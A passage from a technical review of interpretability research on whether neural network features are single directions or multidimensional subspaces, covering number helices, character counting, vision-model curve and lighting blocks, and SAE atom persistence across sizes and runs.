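To test the fit, they ran a model on a sum whose first number was not a and replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to a + b. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J for addition and five other tasks. Each of the three approximations uses nine dimensions or functions.

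| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix preserves most of the information the model uses. It still did better than the principal components on numbers left out of the fit, while a helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the entire activation. But the principal components did better on three of the other tasks, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix misses.

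The proposed mechanism is the strongest argument for treating a circle as one unit. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, the angle of their sum satisfies

cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

Computing even one coordinate of the answer requires both coordinates of both inputs. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 appear to build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. More than 70 percent of the wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, as expected if the circle with period 10 gave the right last digit. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication step inside the model. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which may use additional methods.

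Each neuron takes in only one weighted sum of the activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the inputs of the most important one percent of GPT-J's neurons as sums of waves, each with its own phase. Each neuron therefore reads a single direction within a circle's plane, and the phase determines which one. The plane has no preferred axes if the phases are spread around the circle, but the network may be using particular directions if they cluster at a few angles.

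Their one-dimensional control was a calculation outside the model. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions along it. This gave the right answer for less than 20 percent of sums below 100, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J. Errors that barely lower R² are large enough to confuse neighboring numbers. The calculation suggests why a model might use circles, but it doesn't measure the effect of patching only the line.

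### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with lines of limited width, a task that models learn from ordinary text. The model must count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width, and determine whether the next word fits.

The researchers averaged the model's early activations for every character count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components contained 95 percent of their variance. Removing this six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. As a control, the researchers removed random subspaces of the same size. In a second experiment, they took a line with 42 characters and, within the six dimensions only, replaced the average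 activation for its count with the average for another count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that in a small model trained on line breaks, removing the counting subspace had no effect early in training and did more damage as the curve took shape.

A single direction predicts the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku very well, with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues did not present an intervention on that direction alone, but they explain why it would not be enough. To notice that a line is nearly full, an attention head compares the current count with the line width through an inner product. With one number for each, the inner product simply multiplies them, and the result keeps growing with the count. If the two quantities instead have angles c and w on a circle, the inner product is

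cos c·cos w + sin c·sin w = cos(c − w)

which is largest when they match. The heads they found rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the peak comes slightly before the line is full. One dimension would also leave too little room to separate 150 neighboring counts unless the activations became very long.

Other parts of the same mechanism look more like directions. Several attention heads each write along nearly a single ray, and the curve appears only when their outputs are summed. Near the end of the computation, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces, and a single direction spanning both largely determines whether it breaks the line.

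Ten latents also reconstruct the counting curve well, with two or three active at a time. Dictionaries of different sizes contained latents covering very similar ranges, so these ranges were not arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same computation. They prefer the curve here because it is much simpler, but they found it only by examining the latents first.

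### Patches that activate unused pathways

A successful patch doesn't prove that the network normally uses the subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a patch can mislead. Suppose one direction varies with the day, but later layers don't use it. A second direction would affect the answer, but the activation along it is zero on all normal inputs. In these two coordinates, Monday's activation is (−1, 0) and Friday's is (1, 0).

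Patching the diagonal between the two directions replaces Monday's component along it with Friday's. This adds (1, 1) to Monday's activation, which becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate now has a value that never occurs naturally, and the answer may change to the one for Friday. The diagonal then appears to represent the day, although the network never uses it to determine the day. Adding more directions that hardly vary with the day extends this misleading subspace to any size.

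Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the practical examples were artifacts of the training and evaluation setup.

The objection is most serious when researchers choose a subspace because patching it changes the output. Engels and colleagues instead trained their probe to predict the day, using only the five directions of greatest variance. A direction that stays constant on normal inputs contributes nothing to those components. The helix and the counting subspace also come from fits to normal activations, so this illusion is unlikely to explain the main results. Separating each patch into the part that can affect later layers and the part that can't would still be useful. If the part that can affect later layers doesn't vary with the day on normal inputs, the patch is misleading.

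Setting everything outside the circle to its average may create a combined activation unlike any that the model produces, and the average could affect the model's behavior in unexpected ways.

### Controls for separate directions

Even a patch that works through the normal pathway can't show that a plane is the smallest useful unit, because changing both coordinates changes every direction in the plane, including any that the network uses separately. Engels and colleagues considered a stricter, causal definition of reducibility. Under this definition, a subspace is reducible only if it splits into perpendicular parts that can each switch the answer alone, and the model's outputs for the separate parts combine to give the same answer. They did not adopt it as their main definition because it depends on a chosen set of prompts.

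This definition suggests patching one axis of the weekday plane at a time, in every orientation, as a control. If patching some axis changed the answer nearly as well as patching the whole plane, a single direction would be enough. Engels and colleagues did not report this test. The closest substitute is the straight-line steering by Wurgaft and colleagues, which makes it unlikely that a single direction is enough for all seven days.

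Ruling out seven perpendicular directions requires a different control. As the previous section explained, these directions also form a heptagon when projected onto a suitable plane, but that plane would contain only a third of the variation among the days. If later layers responded in proportion, patching the plane would have on average a third of the effect of a full patch. Patching the plane in early layers had nearly the full effect, which counts against perpendicular directions. It doesn't rule them out, because the steps that Gupta and colleagues observed suggest that later layers can turn a weak signal for a day into a strong one. A direct test would hold the plane at its average and patch everything else, which should still change the answer if the days had perpendicular directions. Engels and colleagues did not include this test among their baselines.

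Seven overlapping directions inside the plane are the hardest alternative to exclude, because the plane patch and the reverse patch would both give the same results if the network used the circle as a whole. The two cases can differ in how the network responds between the days. A network that uses the whole circle should respond about equally to a small rotation from any angle, while one with seven separate states should respond most strongly at the boundaries between them. Gupta and colleagues ran this test for weekdays and found seven spokes, which favor separate states. They recommend testing other proposed manifolds the same way. Numbers and character counts would be good candidates because their proposed mechanisms depend on rotation.

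## Curves, lighting and other multidimensional features in vision models

Vision researchers used subspaces as units long before anyone looked for circles in language models. The visual cortex contains *simple cells*, which respond to an edge with a particular orientation at a particular position, and *complex cells*, which also prefer one orientation but keep responding when the edge moves a little. A single direction is a reasonable model of a simple cell, but a complex cell needs more than one direction, and independent subspace analysis (ISA) offered a way to model it with a subspace.

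### Invariance from the norm of a subspace

Ordinary ICA on small patches of photographs produces filters that resemble simple cells. A filter is a direction in pixel space, and its output is its inner product with the patch. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) grouped the filters into subspaces and made the norms of the patch's projections onto those subspaces, rather than the individual filter outputs, as independent as possible. These norms behaved like complex cells.

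To see why, take a subspace with two filters that match stripes of the same width and orientation, with the stripes of one filter shifted by a quarter of a period. For a striped patch with contrast c and phase φ, the two outputs are roughly

r₁ = c·cos φ, r₂ = c·sin φ

so the norm √(r₁² + r₂²) equals c. Moving the stripes sideways changes φ and therefore both outputs, from (c, 0) to (0, c) after a quarter of a period, but the norm stays the same. The norm measures how strongly the oriented pattern is present, and the angle within the plane gives its exact position.

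A pattern in a photograph can fall anywhere relative to the filters, so all phases should be about equally common. The plane then has no preferred axes, for the same reason as the uniform circle discussed earlier. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's method could not have found preferred axes even if they existed, because it uses norms, which don't depend on the choice of axes. The result is informative because the method grouped filters in a way that gives invariance to position, though nobody had specified that goal. But the data were pixels, so this is evidence about images and not yet about trained networks.

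Fel and colleagues, who developed the block-sparse featurizers described earlier, keep the angle that a complex cell discards. They use a block's norm to tell whether a concept is present and the block's coordinates to tell which version it is.

### From ten neurons to one block

Their main test case is InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 whose early layers contain neurons that respond to curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten of these neurons in a layer called 3b. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and its response falls off in a roughly Gaussian bump as the curve rotates. As one neuron goes quiet the next becomes active, so together they cover most of the 360 degrees. (A curve needs a full turn to return to itself, because an arch turned upside down is a bowl.)

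Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves with different orientations and radii, and the best produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Color and brightness made little difference. A researcher also labeled more than 800 images without seeing how one neuron responded to them, and the neuron's strong activations were highly selective for curves. The team wanted to convince skeptics that single neurons can be meaningful. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) instead describes orientation as a "tuning dimension" of the whole group of neurons. It also mentions that other researchers had found, by hand, paths in a later layer along which the number of fruit, the number of people or the blur of foliage changed.

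The ten curve neurons leave gaps at some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers and found latents that closely matched these neurons and others that filled several of the gaps. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the latent for both orientations weakened and the two single-orientation latents grew stronger. Gorton called this a very early report based on examples.

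These extra latents could be features that were not visible in the neurons, or they could be tiles on a continuous curve. An SAE with an L1 penalty tends to produce tiles whenever it has spare atoms, so finding latents that fill the gaps doesn't show which explanation is right. Fel and colleagues favor tiling. They trained a block-sparse featurizer with 16 dimensions per block and found one block that was active at every orientation and reconstructed all the curves as a single connected shape.

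### Waves within the curve block

To see how the block encodes orientation, Fel and colleagues rotated an artificial curve through 1,800 orientations and recorded the block's contribution to the reconstruction at each angle θ. The contribution returns to its starting point after a full turn, so it is a sum of waves:

m(θ) = m₀ + p₁cos θ + q₁sin θ + p₂cos 2θ + q₂sin 2θ + …

where the p's and q's are fixed vectors. As with the months, each pair spans a plane, and the contribution goes around once in the first plane, twice in the second, and so on.

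The first three of these *modes* contain 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. The first distinguishes all orientations. The second has the same value when a curve is rotated 180 degrees, so it encodes the curve's tilt but not which way it opens. The third repeats every 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues use the second mode to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360. It could also help explain the "echoes" that Cammarata and colleagues saw in earlier layers, where curve neurons respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. Adding the second mode (cos 2θ) to the first (cos θ) gives a high peak at 0 degrees and a lower one at 180.

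Any periodic response has a Fourier series, so finding some variance in the higher modes proves little by itself. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a null test in which they kept only the first mode of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same block. The table gives the percentage of variance in each of the first four modes. The last row is a separate calculation, explained below.

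| Response | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own response to the curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Null: first mode only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Null: first mode plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Separate detectors with 20-degree bumps | 43.4 | 30.1 | 16.4 | 7.0 |

The second and third modes are hundreds of times stronger than in the null test with noise, and even stronger in the network's own response, so neither noise nor the block created them. But the noise was independent from one angle to the next and spread its variance evenly over 900 modes, so almost any response that changes smoothly with orientation would beat this baseline.

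A set of separate detectors would also beat it. If each detector has its own perpendicular axis and responds in a Gaussian bump with standard deviation σ, in radians, the variance in mode ω is proportional to exp(−σ²ω²), whichever orientations the detectors prefer. The last row of the table uses σ equal to 20 degrees, a value chosen to fit, and is close to the network's own response. A bump of this width falls to 8 percent of its height at 45 degrees, and Cammarata and colleagues found activations near zero for some curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The higher modes are real, but they may only reflect the width of the neurons' bumps.

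The size of the block doesn't show whether curves are represented by a subspace or by single directions either, because 16 dimensions are enough to give each of ten curve neurons its own axis. Fel and colleagues call the large number of SAE atoms an artifact of the method, not a property of the network. That may be true of the atoms, but the ten neurons are part of the network. InceptionV1 also applies its ReLU to each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special role.

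On the other hand, no single neuron can determine a curve's orientation. A neuron responds about the same whether the curve is turned 20 degrees clockwise or 20 degrees counterclockwise from its preferred angle, so finding the angle requires comparing at least two neurons. The neurons also respond to overlapping ranges of angles, so their activations depend on one another, and ISA would put them in one block. Orientation is therefore a good example of a multidimensional feature in the statistical sense. It is less clear which unit the later layers use, because Fel and colleagues' analysis of InceptionV1 included no interventions.

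### Lighting and shadow

Researchers studying curves knew what to look for, but Fel and colleagues also searched for new features in DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. They used three-dimensional blocks on the activations of its final layer, and several of these blocks have a recognizable internal order. Fel, Kowal and Byun show that one block responds to arches, and its coordinates change smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top. Another does the same for hands, from the wrist to the fingertips. A third responds to cabbages and cauliflowers. When Fel and colleagues synthesized images for points along a path through this block, leaves gradually turned into florets.

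The smooth change in these examples is weak evidence for a single feature. Neighboring patches of an image usually have similar activations, so a color map of almost any coordinates will look smooth. Cabbage and cauliflower could also have separate directions that share a block because the vegetables look alike.

Lighting allows a stricter test because a renderer can control it exactly. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around and above them. They then ranked all the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the sun's position across the whole series. Of the two blocks that stood out, one had a norm that followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object at every sun height from 15 to 90 degrees, and the other followed the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for all twelve models, so they seem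 to respond to the lighting rather than to a particular object.

Fel and colleagues chose the two blocks and checked them on the same twelve models. Among thousands of blocks, some should follow the sun fairly well by chance, and testing the chosen blocks on new objects would have ruled this out. But the close match at every height makes chance an unlikely explanation.

A more serious problem is that the test doesn't require a subspace. Brightness is a single quantity, so a single direction whose strength rises with sunlight would also pass. Fel and colleagues also use the block's internal coordinate to order degrees of illumination, but an ordering needs only one dimension. They expect an SAE to break lighting into many directions, one for each region and intensity, but did not test one on the rendered scenes.

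An SAE can find features related to lighting. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Hundreds of these latents were active only on *register tokens*, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. The ones they inspected responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. It is unclear whether the lighting latents are fragments of one subspace or separate features.

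### Moving within a block of an image generator

To test whether blocks affect a model's output, Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates images from text. They looked for blocks that matched a concept, such as pretzels. They then prompted SDXL for a picture of a pretzel and ran four generation steps while holding the pretzel block at a chosen value. Different values, taken from real activations, produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

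In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues moved through a block systematically. The activations in a block form a curved cloud, so they fitted a *Kohonen map* to it. This is a flat grid whose points are spread through the cloud so that neighbors on the grid are also close together in the cloud. They set the block to each grid point in turn and generated an image. Across the grid, the coffee images varied smoothly in milk pattern, spoon position and cup design, and the hat images in brim angle, crown shape and orientation. The grid's two axes had no clear meaning of their own. They expected this, because interpretable axes would suggest two separate directions.

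This is causal evidence that the blocks control variation within a concept. But Fel and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no numerical score. They argue that staying within the dense part of a block keeps the images natural, and that single SAE directions can't follow the curved cloud of points there. A combination of several SAE directions could follow it, but they did not test this. They also did not steer within a random 16-dimensional subspace or move in a straight line between the same points. A 16-dimensional block could also contain separate directions for the spoon, the milk and the cup, and changing all of them at once would produce a similar grid.

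### Features that don't form a curve

Orientation suits subspaces unusually well because it is continuous and periodic, so a single coordinate would have to jump somewhere between 0 and 360 degrees. The sun's direction is also continuous and periodic, although the lighting test measured only brightness and shadow. Object categories need not have a natural order, so the success of subspaces with curves is weak evidence about how a network represents categories such as rabbits and foxes.

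Even continuous properties of an image don't always need an indivisible subspace. Fel, Wang and colleagues found that in DINOv2, information about a patch's position shrinks from many dimensions in the early layers to a plane in the last ones, with horizontal and vertical position as its coordinates. The patches form a grid in which every row occurs with every column, so the two coordinates are independent. This feature is separable by the definition of Engels and colleagues, like latitude and longitude, so two directions are enough to represent it. Fel and Wang's SAE also contained pairs of nearly opposite atoms, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Each pair could be a single direction with positive and negative values, which an ordinary SAE has to split into two atoms.

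For categories, Fel, Wang and colleagues propose bounded regions. In their *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*, the model has groups of reference points called *archetypes*. An activation is a sum of contributions from a few groups, and each contribution is a weighted average of the archetypes in its group:

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …, with every zⱼ ≥ 0 and z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + … = 1

Three archetypes form the corners of a filled triangle. A patch of a brown rabbit might lie near the rabbit corner of an animal region and near the brown corner of a color region. The idea follows the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as convex regions, where anything between two members of a category is also a member.

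Such a region has properties of both kinds of unit. The triangle lies in a plane, so a block can reconstruct it, but a block cannot mark the corners, which are special points. Steering should also stop at the archetype, because pushing an activation further along a direction would take it out of the region.

Part of the argument comes from the network's architecture. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights, and the layer sums the heads' outputs, so the result has exactly the proposed form. However, the network computes those vectors from each image, so the corners differ between images, and the architecture doesn't explain why there should be fixed archetypes for rabbits or for brown.

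Fel, Wang and colleagues also stress that their measurements have other possible explanations, and they call their evidence preliminary. They found that a straight line between two patches' activations soon leaves the region where activations occur, whereas a path through neighboring activations stays close to it. The path through neighbors stays close almost by construction. The straight-line result is a problem for the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and contains every straight line between its points. The result fits only if the two patches use different groups of archetypes, or if activations leave much of that convex region empty.

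They also reconstructed the patches of an image from about ten archetypes as accurately as the SAE did. But they chose those ten separately for each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The archetypes fell into clusters that tend to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, one layer's activations may not reveal the regions. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that a sum of convex shapes can generally be split in more than one way. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three line segments and also the sum of two triangles. The same set of activations could therefore come from three one-dimensional features or from two two-dimensional ones. This result concerns only which activations are possible. ICA and ISA also use how often each activation occurs, but they require the features to be independent. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest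 looking at attention weights and earlier layers instead.

Categories can also form hierarchies. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tries to represent these while keeping single directions as the units. It assumes that directions at different levels, such as "animal" and "rabbit", are at right angles, while directions at the same level may overlap. Its SAE finds the active atoms by *matching pursuit*, which picks the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what is left.

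This helps when atoms overlap. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the activation is exactly a. An encoder that takes inner products with both atoms at once gives b a value of 0.8, although b is absent. Matching pursuit selects a first, which leaves no residual, so b stays at zero. Right angles between levels would also remove the ambiguity in the poodle direction described earlier.

Costa and colleagues tested the method on an artificial tree with 11 general concepts, three of which were each divided into three specific concepts. Two common types of SAE shifted the atoms for specific concepts towards those for the general concepts above them. A third type, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels separate but distorted the relations between concepts within a level. Matching pursuit recovered both the separation between levels and the relations within them, as long as concepts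 within a level had low to moderate overlap. On four vision models, including DINOv2, it also reconstructed activations more accurately than the other SAEs with the same number of active atoms.

Costa and colleagues' results show that some failures of ordinary SAEs come from the encoder, and that a better encoder can fix them while every atom remains a single direction. Better reconstruction doesn't prove that these models use hierarchies, since choosing atoms one at a time is a more powerful way to encode any activation. Costa and colleagues also don't present their method as a generally superior SAE, and they warn that it may fit categorical structure poorly.

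## Evidence that many features are single directions

If a network's features are single directions, separately trained SAEs should find many of the same atoms. We have little reason to expect this agreement if the features are curves or surfaces that an SAE can divide up in many equally good ways. Peng and colleagues, who proved the uniqueness theorem for sparse directions discussed earlier, tested this in October 2026. Their results are probably the strongest evidence so far for single directions.

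### The same atoms at different sizes

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that a search engine can find related texts by comparing vectors. Peng and colleagues studied two such models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the vectors of about 90 million texts. They then matched the atoms of each SAE one-to-one with those of every larger SAE, and called an atom *persistent* if it had a partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE.

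In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of the atoms were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4 percent for the Nemotron model. Comparing the latents' values across texts instead of the atoms' directions gave 59.7 and 66.4 percent. A smaller share of atoms persisted in the SAEs with 32,768 latents (48.5 and 38.9 percent), and the persistent atoms tended to belong to the more common latents. The researchers' theory predicts this, because a dictionary that is too small should recover the most common features first.

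They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, such as only the Wikipedia-based datasets or only the others. Between 26 and 59 percent of the atoms in one SAE had a partner in another. The same comparison for principal components gave at most 15 percent, with a median of 1 percent. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat because its components must be at right angles and are ordered by variance, so a slightly different mix of texts can rotate several of them even if the space they span stays the same. One of the five collections also contained the other four, so some pairs of SAEs were trained on many of the same texts.

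Some latents match across the two models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE had a partner in the Nemotron SAE whose values correlated with theirs at 0.7 or more. At a threshold of 0.5, about 27,000 did. Pairs with correlations between 0.5 and 0.7 can still recognizably share a topic, such as trade tariffs (0.65) or half-angle identities in trigonometry (0.58).

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions in thousands of dimensions practically never come that close, so the matches aren't accidents. But tiles could also pass this test. If two SAEs each cover a circle with the same number of evenly spaced atoms, at least four, then every atom in one is within 45 degrees of an atom in the other, however the two sets are rotated. Every atom therefore counts as matched, even though no direction in the plane is special.

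Peng and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which counts a pair only if neither atom has any other partner above 0.7. If eight or more atoms were evenly spaced on the circle, each would have at least two partners, so none would count. Under this rule, the range for the five text collections barely changed, from 26–59 percent to 25–57 percent. Few of the matched atoms can therefore come from a circle covered by many atoms. The rule would usually still count atoms from a circle covered by only four, two axes and their opposites.

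The real SAEs agree with each other less than SAEs trained on simulated data that fit the theory exactly. In simulations with known directions and the correct number of active latents, 94 to 96 percent of latents persisted, even with a stricter threshold for their values (0.8). The gap is consistent with some of the remaining features being subspaces, but it doesn't show that they are, because the simulations had only 4,096 features, which makes them easier.

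### Latents that split and return

Researchers often see *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. The narrower latents could be tiling a manifold, each covering a smaller piece of it. If so, an even larger SAE should divide the manifold into still smaller pieces, and there is no reason to expect the broad latent to reappear.

Peng and colleagues found cases where it does come back. They gave the Gemini model single English words and looked for latents that detect a word's first letter or first two letters. For each category, they chose the best latent and threshold on half the words and tested them on the other half. The table shows the percentage of test words on which the best latent for an initial "a" was active.

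| Latents in the SAE | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of these words instead of the general latent. The largest SAE had both the separate latents and the general one.

They explain this with "molecules", latents whose directions combine several true feature directions. Suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" each have a direction, and a text about a cat contains both pet and cat. An SAE with two latents available can point one along pet + cat and the other along pet + dog. Each text then needs only one active latent, but no latent is active for all pets. With three latents, the SAE can represent pet, cat and dog separately. The third latent helps only if the strengths of pet and cat vary separately or if other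 pets occur, because otherwise the two mixed latents already reconstruct the activations for every text.

The prefix atoms fit this account. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "ab" atom was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" atom plus 0.36 times its "a" atom. Atoms that share an ingredient are similar to one another, so a cluster of similar atoms, the starting point for searches like that of Engels and colleagues, need not lie on a curve. The two explanations imply opposite changes in similarity as an SAE grows. Tiles of one manifold should become more similar, whereas molecules should separate into atoms with less in common. Among 22 atoms for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072.

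The dip in the middle also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 active latents per text, as many as the largest. The splitting therefore seems to come from a limit on active latents that is too strict. Dalili and Mahdavi had shown that such a limit can also force an SAE to tile a subspace, so we can't tell a tiled subspace from a molecule just by seeing a latent split.

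The broader results are consistent with the prefix example. At each level of the hierarchies for word prefixes, continents and countries, and living things from kingdom to genus, one of the two largest SAEs had the highest average detection score. The largest Gemini SAE also contained chains of latents, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, in which the narrower latent is rarely active without the broader one.

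All of these are categories, and nobody had suggested that initial letters form a curve, so colors would be a harder test. Peng and colleagues picked eight color latents and found that their values alone reproduce much of the arrangement of 374 colors in the embeddings. The same latents respond to color words in several languages and to paintings, so each looks like a separate feature. But tiling would also produce eight latents spread over the hues. Measuring the angles between their atoms at several SAE sizes would help decide between the two explanations, but the published comparison of angles covers only the prefixes.

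### Atoms that do not match

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed changes many of its atoms. For the Gemini model, with 512 latents, 92 percent of atoms had a match in the second run. This fell to 87 percent with 4,096 latents and 54 percent with 32,768. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ordinary SAEs shared as little as 30 percent of their features between runs.

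Song and colleagues think much of this instability comes from the choice of SAE and how it is trained. On artificial data with 16 directions in eight dimensions, the atoms of a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. On activations from a language model, where the true directions are unknown, matched atoms from different TopK runs had an average similarity of about 0.80.

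Bhalla and colleagues instead suggest that many tilings of one manifold are equally good and each run settles on a different one. But for circles, this would not produce much disagreement by these measures. Two sets of four evenly spaced atoms, rotated at random relative to each other, have an average similarity of 0.90 after matching, and two sets of eight have 0.97. An average of 0.80 is therefore not evidence against tiling, but tiled circles can't explain an average that low.

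The explanation can account for atoms with no partner above 0.7 only if features have more than two dimensions or the two SAEs assign different numbers of atoms to the same feature. If both SAEs have atoms pointing in both directions along perpendicular axes, the similarity between an atom and its best partner is at least 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.58 in three, and 0.35 in eight.

If features are directions, an unmatched atom should be either a rare feature that only one SAE learned or a molecule that larger SAEs decompose into several atoms. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE responds to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Peng and colleagues approximated its atom with 17 atoms from the largest SAE, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.975. Several of these 17 atoms had a single clear meaning. By a rough calculation, 17 atoms chosen the same way from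 a random dictionary of that size would reach only about 0.35.

If features are subspaces, each unmatched atom in one SAE should also be a combination of a few atoms in the other. But in this case the relation should hold in both directions and between SAEs of the same size, because the atoms that tile a subspace in one SAE can be built from those in the other. Adding latents would not remove this relation. The two sets of atoms should also span the same subspace.

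The Llama SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues came close to this, with poorly matched latents but similar codes for each manifold. This is weaker support than it seems, because any two SAEs with accurate reconstructions must agree on the geometry to some extent. Unmatched atoms also tend to be rare, but this doesn't help much because fine tiling produces rare latents too. For example, one of 32 equal tiles on a circle is active on only a 32nd of the inputs that contain the feature. A more direct test would compare the spans of small groups of unmatched atoms from two runs, whereas Peng and colleagues matched only individual atoms.

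### Neurons with one main job

Some of the newest evidence for directions comes from individual neurons, which most researchers had stopped treating as units of interpretability. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

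These neurons are in the MLP layers of a language model, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, as in InceptionV1. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its value and adds the result to the activations passed between layers. The architecture therefore guarantees that a neuron writes along a single direction, but whether that direction has a single meaning has to be tested.

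In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that most neurons have one main function at each *pole*, meaning their positive or negative values. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main function, another 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

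This difference comes partly from better tools and newer models, and partly from a broader idea of what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then later in training "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this kind of expansion to related patterns *recursive generalization* and considers it orderly, but a stricter judge might count several jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what one considers a single thing.

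In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to only some of the model's subnetworks. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated modes. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

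Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' values to zero on each token, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number per token grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a single function, a list of them is not a short description of what the model is doing. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or tested the 90 percent estimate.

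*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely answer.

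To read these contributions, they used a lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). As Elie's *J-space, open models* describes, researchers nudge the activation at one layer, record how the final layer changes, and average over many prompts. This shows which words a vector at that layer typically makes more likely.

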